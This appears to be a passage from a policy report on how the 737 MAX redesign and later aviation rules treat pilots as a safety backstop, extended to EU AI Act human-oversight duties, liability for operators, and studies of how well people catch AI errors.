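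Pilots also remain responsible for any runaway stabilizer that the computers fail to stop, although the FAA considers such a runaway extremely improbable. The revised checklist now covers stabilizer movement that is wrong for the flight conditions as well as continuous movement, so it would fit the bursts that MCAS produced. It also adds controlling airspeed with the thrust levers to the steps that pilots must know from memory.

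Regulators disagreed about how much noise a crew should have to tolerate. Some foreign authorities suggested letting pilots silence a false stick shaker by pulling its circuit breaker. The FAA tried this in 42 simulator runs. The pilots eventually managed it, but not with their seat belts and shoulder harnesses properly fastened, and one had to leave his seat. In another case, pulling the wrong breaker silenced the stick shaker but created new faults that were hard to notice. The FAA rejected the idea, which seems right given those results. However, the tests don't show that pilots can comfortably ignore a false warning.

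The FAA rated a false stick shaker as a "major" failure, which means it still assumed that crews would cope. Its evidence was better than Boeing's had been, because airline crews flew realistic scenarios without being told to perform particular actions. The scenarios included a vane that was 40 degrees off and one that broke away during takeoff. But there were only four crews, and each flew at least four of the seven scenarios. Even if all four had handled a given scenario perfectly, the result could not rule out, with 95 percent confidence, that half of all crews would fail. The redesign is more convincing than the test because the stabilizer no longer keeps moving if a crew responds slowly.

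Indonesia's investigators had asked Boeing to design for a wider range of pilots. The FAA replied that the new MCAS tolerates different techniques, such as short or long presses of the trim switches. This is an improvement because incomplete trimming was central to both crashes.

### Design first, pilot action last

The redesign largely follows the order of preference that the JATR team urged on the FAA. Engineers should work down this list and rely on a later step only for what the earlier ones cannot achieve:

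1. Eliminate the hazard.
2. Reduce it with design features, such as a second sensor or a limit on movement.
3. Warn the crew.
4. Rely on procedures and training.

Boeing could not easily take the first step because the MAX still needed MCAS and Boeing did not propose a replacement. It therefore reduced the hazard with software, then improved the alerts, checklists and training.

The main reason for this order is that a design feature protects every aircraft on every flight, while a procedure works only if the pilots recognize when to use it. JATR's other reason was that engineers cannot foresee everything, so it wanted manufacturers to add fault tolerance, as far as practicable, to cover unforeseen situations and unconfirmed assumptions. On this view, a second sensor is useful even if the engineers believe that pilots will cope, because the engineers might be wrong.

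The team also warned that an aircraft can meet every regulation and still be unsafe if its systems interact in ways regulators did not anticipate. It wanted reviews of modified aircraft to cover unchanged parts that affect the changed ones, such as the MAX's angle-of-attack sensors.

Protective features add complexity and can fail too. During flight tests of the new software, a warning light came on because the two computers were working from slightly different data, and Boeing had to revise the software again. Switching MCAS off whenever the sensors disagree also means that the aircraft must be safe without it, and the FAA tested this and found that it was. These problems are a reason to test protective features carefully, but they are small compared with the risk of relying on pilots to rescue the aircraft without warning.

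### The 2020 Act

Congress wrote some of these ideas into law in December 2020, in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. GAMA's working group reprinted the sections that deal most directly with pilots:

- **Section 115** tells the FAA to write rules for manufacturers that modify an existing airliner. They must assess each significant change, consider its effects on the whole aircraft, and assume realistic pilot response times. They must update the assessment after later changes and give the FAA the underlying data and assumptions.
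- **Section 119** orders an expert review of what manufacturers and the FAA assume about pilots, including how they respond to several conflicting alerts. The review must consider differences in competence and training around the world. The section also bars the FAA from certifying a new or modified airliner unless the manufacturer has used realistic response times, based on tests or other technical evidence.
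- **Section 128** gives the FAA a year to revise its policies so that manufacturers' evaluations use pilots from the airlines expected to fly the aircraft, with varying levels of experience.

Under rules like those in Section 115, Boeing would have had to disclose its assumptions about the crew. It would also have had to reassess the extension of MCAS to low speeds if the FAA considered that change significant.

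The ban on certification in Section 119 starts only after the FAA issues the regulations that follow from the expert review, as Abbott (2021) explained in *FAA Human Factors and Systems Safety Activities*. The Act also lets the FAA's administrator decide which of the review's recommendations need regulations, so the agency had considerable control over when the ban would begin. In February 2021 the FAA was just starting a review of the research on how quickly pilots respond to alerts.

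Section 128 addresses the difference between test pilots and airline pilots, but a manufacturer could satisfy it with a small group of pilots. A small group might reveal an obvious design problem but could not show how reliable crews would be.

### The NTSB's seven recommendations

The NTSB had made seven recommendations in September 2019, numbered A-19-10 to A-19-16. The FAA gave its position on each when it cleared the MAX to fly again:

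| Recommendation | What the NTSB wanted | FAA position, November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| A-19-10 | Reassess the MAX with all alerts considered, and improve the design or training where necessary | Reviewed the new safety analysis and the revised procedures |
| A-19-11 | Do the same for other US-certified airliners | Still developing a plan |
| A-19-12 | Tell foreign regulators about A-19-11 | Covered by the same plan |
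| A-19-13 | Develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots | To be considered in a wider research plan |
| A-19-14 | Require manufacturers to use those methods | Same |
| A-19-15 | Develop standards for tools that help pilots identify a failure | Same |
| A-19-16 | Require such tools on airliners | Same |

The FAA had acted on the MAX, but the recommendations for the rest of the industry were still plans. The last two recommendations could matter a great deal for failures like those on the accident flights. A diagnostic tool might have told the crews that one bad sensor explained the stick shaker, the conflicting airspeeds and the stabilizer movement.

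### A missing method

GAMA's working group found in 2023 that manufacturers still had no structured method for checking the assumptions about crews in their hazard assessments. The rules required manufacturers to judge how a failure would affect pilots, but no guidance explained how to validate that judgment.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had reached the same conclusion. Its 2022 memo on human factors in hazard assessments describes how to break the crew's response into tasks and ties the amount of scrutiny to how confident engineers can be in the assumed response. A familiar response to a clear alarm would need less evidence than an unfamiliar response to several conflicting ones. Under that approach, an unwanted MCAS activation should have received extensive scrutiny.

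GAMA proposed that safety engineers identify the failures whose ratings depend on pilots and that human factors specialists test those cases. The test results would then inform the ratings, and airlines would monitor whether the assumptions behind the ratings held in service. This monitoring depends on complete defect reports, which the first Lion Air crew did not provide.

The NTSB wanted the FAA to develop the methods, but GAMA wanted industry to do it. GAMA reasonably points out that under the FAA's own procedures, the agency approves a manufacturer's data and does not endorse particular techniques. Manufacturers also know their systems best. But they benefit financially when a failure gets a mild rating, so the FAA would need enough specialists to challenge their results, and JATR found in 2019 that the agency had very few.

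The FAA updated its basic safety rule in August 2024. The revised section 25.1309 sets the limits for major, hazardous and catastrophic failures in the regulation itself and requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe. A new circular, AC 25.1309-1B, replaced the 1988 guidance. An advisory group had recommended this kind of update in the early 2000s, and JATR had urged the FAA to speed it up.

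The new rule makes it harder for a manufacturer to mix old and new guidance, as Boeing had. But it might not have prevented the original mistake, because a ban on single failures that cause a catastrophe does not help if the assessment is based on the assumption that pilots will handle the failure, and so does not classify it as catastrophic.

### The MAX 7 and MAX 10

The 2020 Act also required newly certified airliners to have a crew-alerting system that separates warnings, cautions and advisories and helps pilots decide what to deal with first. The requirement took effect in December 2022, before the FAA had certified the MAX 7 and MAX 10, the smallest and largest versions of the MAX. Congress exempted both that month.

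The main argument for an exemption was that many pilots fly several versions of the 737, and different alerts on each could confuse them. The older 737 NG had also flown more than 170 million hours with essentially the same alerting system. The FAA cited that record in its 2020 review, but it is weak evidence about failures that only the MAX could have. Boeing had used the consistency argument earlier to avoid applying newer alerting rules to the whole MAX. JATR objected that this argument assumed MAX pilots would come from the NG. Air Canada, for example, had never bought a 737 before the MAX, and the first officer of Ethiopian 302 was new to the type.

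As a condition of the exemption, Congress required Boeing to add a system that calculates the angle of attack from other data, as a check on the two vanes, and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. These changes address two of the remaining burdens on the crew, including the stick shaker problem, which the FAA left unsolved in 2020.

The FAA certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026 after reviewing its flight controls, crew alerting and human factors, according to the agency's certification statement (FAA, 2026). Centre for Aviation's *Boeing receives FAA certification for 737 MAX 7* (2026) reported that the agency required updates to the flight control software and crew-alerting system, and a redesigned engine anti-ice system. The MAX 10 followed in October. Ryan's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (2026) reported that its approval triggered new safety requirements across the MAX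 fleet. The exemption gives airlines three years from that approval to upgrade the aircraft they already fly.

### The FAA's four categories of automation

The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) looks more broadly at what designers ask of pilots. It classifies individual tasks rather than whole aircraft, because one aircraft may automate different tasks to very different degrees. The framework offers principles to guide future approvals but does not impose new requirements by itself.

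| Category | Can the automation do the task? | Must the pilot monitor it? | Can the pilot do the task? | What this asks of the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No, it only helps | Yes | Yes | Do the task with the automation's help |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes | Notice poor performance, then correct it or take over |
| Alternative | Yes, though perhaps not in all conditions | No | Yes | Do the task when the automation is unavailable |
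| Autonomous | Yes, in all conditions | No | No | Nothing for that task |

Being a backstop is most demanding for pilots when they supervise automation. According to the FAA's framework, they must understand the systems well enough to predict their behavior in time to intervene. They may also lack practice at tasks that automation usually does. The FAA adds that traditional ways of assessing failures do not consider the range of pilot behavior.

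The framework does not classify MCAS, but its categories help describe the original problem. Boeing's manuals treated MCAS as something pilots could ignore, which would suit alternative or autonomous automation. But its safety assessment relied on pilots to notice and correct failures, as they would with supervised automation. Pilots were therefore responsible for supervising MCAS without knowing enough about it to do so. The revised MCAS is closer to alternative automation because it detects the most likely sensor failures, switches itself off and leaves the pilot with an aircraft that is safe to fly without it.

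The FAA holds the designer responsible for making a system that is safe given how pilots can be expected to perform and behave. A manufacturer that chooses supervised automation should therefore be able to say how the pilot will notice a failure and how long that will take.

### The case for keeping pilots

Although relying on pilots is the last resort, the FAA argues against automating too much of their work, mainly because pilots make the system resilient. Designers must make assumptions about the aircraft, the weather and airline operations, and real flights sometimes fall outside those assumptions. A pilot can respond to a failure or combination of events that nobody planned for. If a task is fully autonomous, the pilot has no way to perform it, so the automation must handle every possible condition correctly.

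The argument is strong, but the benefit is hard to measure. Accident statistics probably understate it because they leave out the problems that crews solve. The FAA also concedes that unforeseen situations can be very hard to diagnose, so having a pilot aboard doesn't guarantee a rescue.

The argument is compatible with JATR's order of preference, since designers can only protect against failures that somebody has foreseen. It gives little support to the original MCAS, because a false angle-of-attack reading was foreseeable and Boeing could have protected against it by comparing sensor readings. Leaving known faults to the crew also uses up attention that pilots may need for an unforeseen one.

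Keeping pilots for their resilience also places demands on the design. The FAA wants designers to consider what information and controls pilots would need in unforeseen conditions, and to keep learning from such conditions once the aircraft is in service. It also wants simpler automation, with fewer modes and predictable behavior. These principles will be harder to apply to some operations that companies now propose, in which a few people manage a larger number of aircraft. Each person would have less time to understand any one aircraft's problem, and some tasks would no longer have manual controls.

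## Human oversight requirements for AI and liability for failure

The FAA's automation framework makes designers responsible for what they ask of pilots. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides a similar responsibility between the company that develops an AI system (the provider) and the organization that uses it (the deployer). For high-risk systems, both must enable people to notice errors and step in. This category includes systems for critical areas of education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine, as Langer, Lazar and Baum note in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025).

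### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the Act's text on human oversight as amended in July 2026. Article 14(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under Article 14(2), the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, on subjects such as accuracy, data and cybersecurity.

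The third paragraph requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. A provider can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. It may therefore leave much of the oversight to its customers, for example by telling them to have a second person review every rejected loan application. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a recital adds that a system should, where appropriate, have built-in limits that it cannot override and be responsive to its human operator. Recitals explain the Act's aims but are not binding by themselves.

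The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output despite evidence against it
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
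- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

The requirement on automation bias is weaker than it may sound, because an overseer can be aware of the bias and still give in to it. Meeting the requirement for a safe state takes more than a stop button. For example, the MAX's cutout switches stopped MCAS but left the Ethiopian crew with an aircraft badly out of trim.

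The fifth paragraph applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorized people have separately confirmed it. If each reviewer misses one false match in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss one in a hundred. If the second reviewer usually defers to the first, both will miss close to one in ten.

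EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception may remove the protection from the people who need it most.

### What deployers must do

The deployer must assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The 2026 amendment did not change this wording, which also appears in the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

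Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system operates. If they have reason to think it presents a risk even when they follow the instructions, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must report serious incidents immediately and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. These duties could expose a recurring fault that no single overseer recognizes. After the first Lion Air flight, the next crew depended on a defect report that left out the most important facts.

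Article 26 lets deployers decide how to organize human oversight. It does not set minimum training, a maximum workload or a limit on how many systems one person may oversee. Some freedom is sensible because a hospital and a bank need different arrangements, but a deployer under pressure to save money can technically comply by using a hurried reviewer.

### Postponed dates and unfinished standards

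Providers and deployers do not have to meet these requirements yet. Most of the high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment passed that year, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring
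- 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The law presumes that a system meets a requirement if it conforms to the corresponding harmonized standard, a European standard published in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission requested the standards for high-risk systems in May 2023. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard, on quality management, by the time of the update.

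The standard on human oversight is still a draft. Its contents list, in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body, includes several subjects that Boeing's safety assessment handled badly, including the time available to react, overload and conflict, and the transition to a safe state. It also lists sections on testing for automation bias, keeping biometric reviewers independent of each other, and cases where nobody could intervene in real time.

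The draft divides oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review after the fact. It has no category for cases where operators must recover from a failure without warning, as the MAX pilots had to. The final requirements may differ from the draft, which was open to public comment in Germany until 7 October 2026, according to DIN.

Official guidance is also incomplete. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover which systems count as high-risk, and the Commission plans separate guidelines on what providers and deployers of those systems must do. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Meanwhile, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued its own guideline on Article 14. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025)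 is a draft of international guidance on overseeing AI systems.

Texas AI regulation puts much less emphasis on the individual overseer. According to Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the state's Responsible AI Governance Act protects developers from liability if they comply with a recognized risk-management framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Htin also describes a California bill, SB 833, that took nearly the opposite approach by proposing real-time monitoring and human approval before an AI system could carry out actions in critical infrastructure.

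### MAX pilots and AI overseers compared

One way to compare the AI Act with Boeing's assumptions about pilots is to ask what someone must demonstrate and what the law presumes. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the documents a provider must prepare, including signed test reports and an assessment of the necessary oversight measures. The Commission's *Article 9* page, on risk management, requires tests against metrics the provider sets in advance.

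| What the backstop needs | What Boeing assumed or provided | What the AI Act requires | Demonstrated or presumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Pilots would notice unwanted trim from its effects | The system must let overseers monitor it and detect anomalies | Means demonstrated; actual detection presumed |
| Understanding | Pilots needed only the symptom and the procedure | The system must let overseers understand its capacities and limits | Information demonstrated; comprehension presumed |
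| Time | About four seconds | No specific response time | Presumed |
| Working override | The cockpit controls would be enough | Overseers must be able to override outputs and halt the system safely | Control demonstrated; successful use under pressure presumed |
| Training | A short computer course that left out MCAS | Deployers must assign trained, competent people | Deployer must provide it; effectiveness presumed |
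| Validation with representative users | Simulator tests that left out the other alerts | Tests of the system, with no explicit duty to test typical overseers | Presumed |

A strict regulator could demand more than the last column suggests, because Article 9 requires testing to ensure that the system meets all the requirements in its part of the Act, including effective oversight. But neither Article 9 nor Annex IV requires providers to measure how many errors overseers catch. Providers must give "due consideration" to the knowledge and training they can expect of a deployer, and a reasonable guess could satisfy that requirement.

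The Act does get the order of protections right. Article 9 requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for the remaining risks, and then supply information and training. JATR recommended much the same order to the FAA after the MAX crashes.

Boeing's circular reasoning could still recur because the provider also has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose a system makes a harmful error in 2% of cases, and the provider assumes that overseers will catch 90% of these errors. The remaining rate is 0.2%, which may look low enough to make further design work unnecessary. If overseers actually catch only half, the rate is 1%, five times what the provider accepted.

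Langer and colleagues describe two ways to check whether oversight meets the law. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. A checklist takes few resources, but a company could tick every item without its overseers catching any errors. Alternatively, the auditor could have overseers monitor the system for a set period, and record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly.

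Langer and colleagues acknowledge that such experiments require expertise and may not carry over from one workplace to another. It is also unclear how often companies should repeat them after a software update or a change of staff. The researchers suggest using checklists, and adding experiments where a checklist gives no clear answer. But a checklist can give a clear answer to the wrong question. Boeing's paperwork would probably have passed a checklist, since pilots had type ratings, a procedure and a set of switches.

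### Where the comparison breaks down

An airline pilot holds a license, qualifies on a particular type of aircraft and follows the same procedures as other pilots of that type. An AI overseer may have no comparable qualification, and may supervise several systems that make different decisions and fail in different ways. In one day, the overseer might encounter a misread document, an invented fact and a biased ranking. Each error may require different expertise to detect, and practice at finding one kind may not help with the others.

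Pilots also usually know what a good outcome looks like. An aircraft that dives toward the ground has plainly failed, but people may disagree about whether a hiring system treated an applicant fairly. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once. Some failures also show up only across many cases, so a reviewer who sees one reasonable rejection at a time cannot tell that the system rejects one group too often.

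Other differences make oversight easier than it was on the MAX. A loan officer can usually set an application aside to think about it, so the four-second problem does not arise. The officer can also decide the case without the system, which is close to the simple shutdown Bainbridge preferred where a process allowed it.

Overseers' performance is also much easier to measure than pilots'. Establishing a 1% failure rate for pilots would take about 300 surprise tests, each with a crew and a simulator, but a company could slip 300 known errors into its reviewers' ordinary work over a few weeks. AESIA's guideline lists a "forced error" among its awareness measures, presumably meaning something similar. Planted errors may be more obvious than real ones, so the results could overstate reviewers' performance. Still, the practical excuse for relying on untested assumptions is weaker for a loan or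 hiring system than it was for an airliner.

### Do oversight rules legitimize flawed systems?

The policy scholar Ben Green made the best-known case against relying on such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that they share two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies expect of them. Second, the policies therefore give agencies and the public a false sense of security, so governments adopt faulty or controversial algorithms that they might otherwise have rejected. Vendors and agencies can then avoid responsibility by blaming the person assigned to check the algorithm.

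The second flaw means that oversight can do harm even if it catches many errors. Suppose an agency's staff make the wrong decision in 3% of cases. A new algorithm is wrong in 10%. Its overseers catch half of those errors and add none of their own, so 5% of decisions are still wrong and applicants are worse off than before. If the agency would not have bought the algorithm without the promise of human review, the review helped to cause the extra errors.

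Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the institution. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm and provide empirical evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would review that justification before the agency could proceed. A similar rule would have required Boeing to show that ordinary crews recognized an MCAS failure before it could rely on their response in its safety analysis.

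One reply is that badly designed oversight fails, and that people can design it better. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, set out a framework for doing so, based on a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science center in Germany. They define oversight as a deliberate activity, with people assigned to it and trained for it. They judge its effectiveness by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having someone in the loop is not enough by itself.

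The framework separates the task that the AI system performs from the work of overseeing it, then asks five questions about the overseers:

1. Is the relevant information available to them in time?
2. Can they pick it out?
3. Do they interpret it correctly?
4. Do they have the authority, skill and willingness to act?
5. Is there an intervention that would work in the circumstances?

MAX crews had trouble with nearly all of these, from the missing alert to the trim wheel that would not turn. An engineer who had answered the questions honestly would have struggled to give the pilots full credit as a backstop.

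Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into three layers. One person, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-generated report, checks individual outputs as they appear. Others review results in aggregate and can retrain or redesign the system, and compliance staff enforce legal and contractual duties. This answers part of Green's criticism, because somebody is responsible for finding patterns that the front-line reviewer cannot see and has the power to suspend the system.

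They tested a planning template based on the framework in hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring test showed that two designated overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other. The same could happen with the AI Act's two-person biometric check. But the trials tested whether people could use the template, not whether it reduced harm, so they are weak evidence that the resulting oversight would work.

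The Dagstuhl group accepts that oversight can become symbolic, that productivity targets may reward people for approving outputs quickly, and that using AI can erode the expertise needed to check it. The group also thinks real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems made up of many interacting agents. Green likewise thinks oversight can fail, and both want evidence of its effects. They differ mainly in emphasis. Green concentrates on whether an institution should use a system at all, while the Dagstuhl group concentrates on how to oversee one that is in use. Where the evidence is missing and the decisions are serious, Green's position seems safer, because the people affected would otherwise be the ones harmed if oversight turned out not to work.

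### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had limited control over the failure. She called this common result a "moral crumple zone", a term she introduced and then developed in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and Air France 447.

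Boeing's chief executive publicly put part of the blame on the MAX pilots, which fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. But operators can also make real and serious mistakes, so applying the term requires showing that the person had little practical control and that the blame was out of proportion to it. Two American driving cases give mixed results on this test.

**The Uber crash.** In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car, with a television show streaming on her phone. The NTSB found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving and relied on the safety driver to intervene.

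The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's inattention. It also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment and for doing too little about drivers' tendency to become complacent. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had settled with Herzberg's family. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offense, and received three years of supervised probation. No court decided how to divide the fault between her and Uber.

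Htin treats the case as a clear example of an operator who absorbed blame for a design failure. That is largely right in criminal law, since Vasquez was the only defendant. It is less clear that she lacked control, because she had working brakes and a steering wheel, and the NTSB thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. Htin attributes her streaming a show to the way attention fades during passive monitoring. That may explain why her mind wandered, but she also chose to turn the show on. The stronger criticism of Uber is that it knew people became inattentive in this job and still assigned only one person to it.

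**The Tesla verdict.** In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and reached for it with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. The car went through a stop sign and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal.

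The jury put most of the fault on the nearest human, as Elish's theory would predict. But McGee had considerable control over the car, and the verdict cost Tesla far more than its one-third share of the compensation. A civil jury can find both that a driver behaved badly and that the manufacturer should have expected it, whereas a prosecution of one person does not allow fault to be divided this way. Whether an overseer becomes a crumple zone may therefore depend a good deal on whether the accident leads to a civil case or a prosecution.

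### A duty that nobody can fulfill

Htin argues more broadly that oversight laws can themselves create the problem, because they require a person to be present but do not ensure that the person can do the job. If regulators assign a task that people cannot perform reliably, some failure is inevitable, and the overseer becomes a "liability sponge" for defects in the system. He describes social workers who use predictive software in child welfare cases. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a child comes to harm, but also blame them if they follow the software and it discriminates.

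He develops the point with the Learned Hand formula, which American courts use to judge negligence. A party is negligent if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. If a $10,000 check would have removed a 1% chance of a $5 million loss, the expected loss was $50,000 and skipping the check was negligent.

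The formula works poorly when the precaution is beyond human ability. Htin imagines a hospital that buys an AI tool because it finds tumors that doctors cannot see. Doctors then cannot verify its findings by eye, so B is effectively infinite. Htin recognizes that the formula, read strictly, would clear the doctor. The patient might then have nobody to sue. He expects courts to rely on hindsight instead and reason that because harm occurred, someone must have been careless.

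Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act place oversight duties on providers and deployers rather than on the individual overseer, so providers and deployers are in breach if effective oversight is impossible. An overseer could still be sued, prosecuted or dismissed under other rules, and the company may try to use the formal assignment of responsibility as evidence against that person. The Act therefore reduces the danger that Htin describes but does not remove it.

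Htin would move more of the legal burden to those who can prevent harm most cheaply. Deployers who put a person in the loop would be negligent unless they designed the job around human abilities and trained that person for failures as well as normal operation. Developers would be presumed negligent after an unexplained harm, but could rebut the presumption by showing they had followed a recognized standard. On the MAX, the cheapest precaution was probably to compare two sensors already on the aircraft, and only the manufacturer could have arranged that.

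The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. According to Htin, it requires courts to presume that an AI system caused the harm if the system's technical complexity makes causation excessively difficult for the victim to prove, unless the developer can rebut this.

However, developers can follow a standard and still be wrong about human overseers, which weakens compliance as a defense. Boeing's assumptions about pilots were wrong even though they largely followed FAA guidance. If a standard requires only documentation, a developer could escape liability by fully documenting an oversight arrangement that had never caught an error. The defense would be more convincing if the developer also had to show how often typical overseers caught the system's mistakes.

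## How well people catch errors made by AI

In most experiments that measured how often people catch an AI system's errors, people missed a large share of them. In one test, professional software testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. People who work with AI often do better than people who work alone, but that finding measures their overall performance, not how many of the AI's errors they catch.

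### Better results and caught errors

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways oversight can reduce harm, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, a person notices a bad output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person and the system do better together than either would alone.

Synergy is the hardest to achieve, so it may look like proof that people are catching the AI's errors. But the combined error count has two parts:

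errors left = AI errors that the person misses + correct outputs that the person wrongly changes

Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong, while a person working alone would get 150 wrong. Two reviewers check the system's decisions:

| | AI errors caught | Correct outputs wrongly changed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 30 of 100 | 10 | 80 |
| Second reviewer | 80 of 100 | 120 | 140 |

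The first reviewer and the AI together do better than either does alone, even though the reviewer misses 70% of the AI's errors. The second reviewer catches most of the errors but leaves the results worse than if nobody had checked. An improvement in average results matters little if a few of the missed errors are disastrous.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

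Whether people improved on the AI's results depended on who was better at the task. In one bird identification task, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time and people 55%, but together they reached only 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. People who are good at a task probably have a better sense of when to overrule the machine.

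These experiments predate current AI models, which outperform people at many more tasks. If the pattern still holds, more reviewers are now in the position of the people judging hotel reviews. But the meta-analysis compared overall performance, so it does not show what share of the AI's errors people caught.

### Doctors working with AI

The best evidence that AI can help doctors comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. *Interval Cancer, Sensitivity, and Specificity* (Gommers et al., The Lancet, January 2026) reports its full results. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, software scored each mammogram for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

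Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, without raising more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. In interim results, AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

The trial was large, randomized and conducted in ordinary screening, so it is strong evidence for the arrangement as a whole, but not evidence that radiologists catch the software's mistakes. The improvement may have come mostly from the software pointing out cancers that radiologists would otherwise have missed. The trial was not designed to measure how often radiologists found a cancer that the software had scored as low risk.

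An earlier experiment did test this kind of error. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
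| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups of radiologists performed almost identically when the AI's suggestions were correct. They differed only when a suggestion was wrong, and even the most experienced radiologists were then right less than half the time. Automation bias may not explain the whole drop, because some of those mammograms may have been hard to classify anyway. Wrong suggestions were also much more common than they would be in a good screening program. Still, a hospital that tested its staff only with correct suggestions would not have discovered that the inexperienced radiologists could barely serve as a check on the AI.

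Doctors who use chatbots show a similar weakness. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan on six written cases, with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those who received only sound advice. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

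Long use of AI may also weaken the skills a reviewer needs. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centers that introduced software to highlight possible growths during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The researchers compared examinations that doctors performed without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648.

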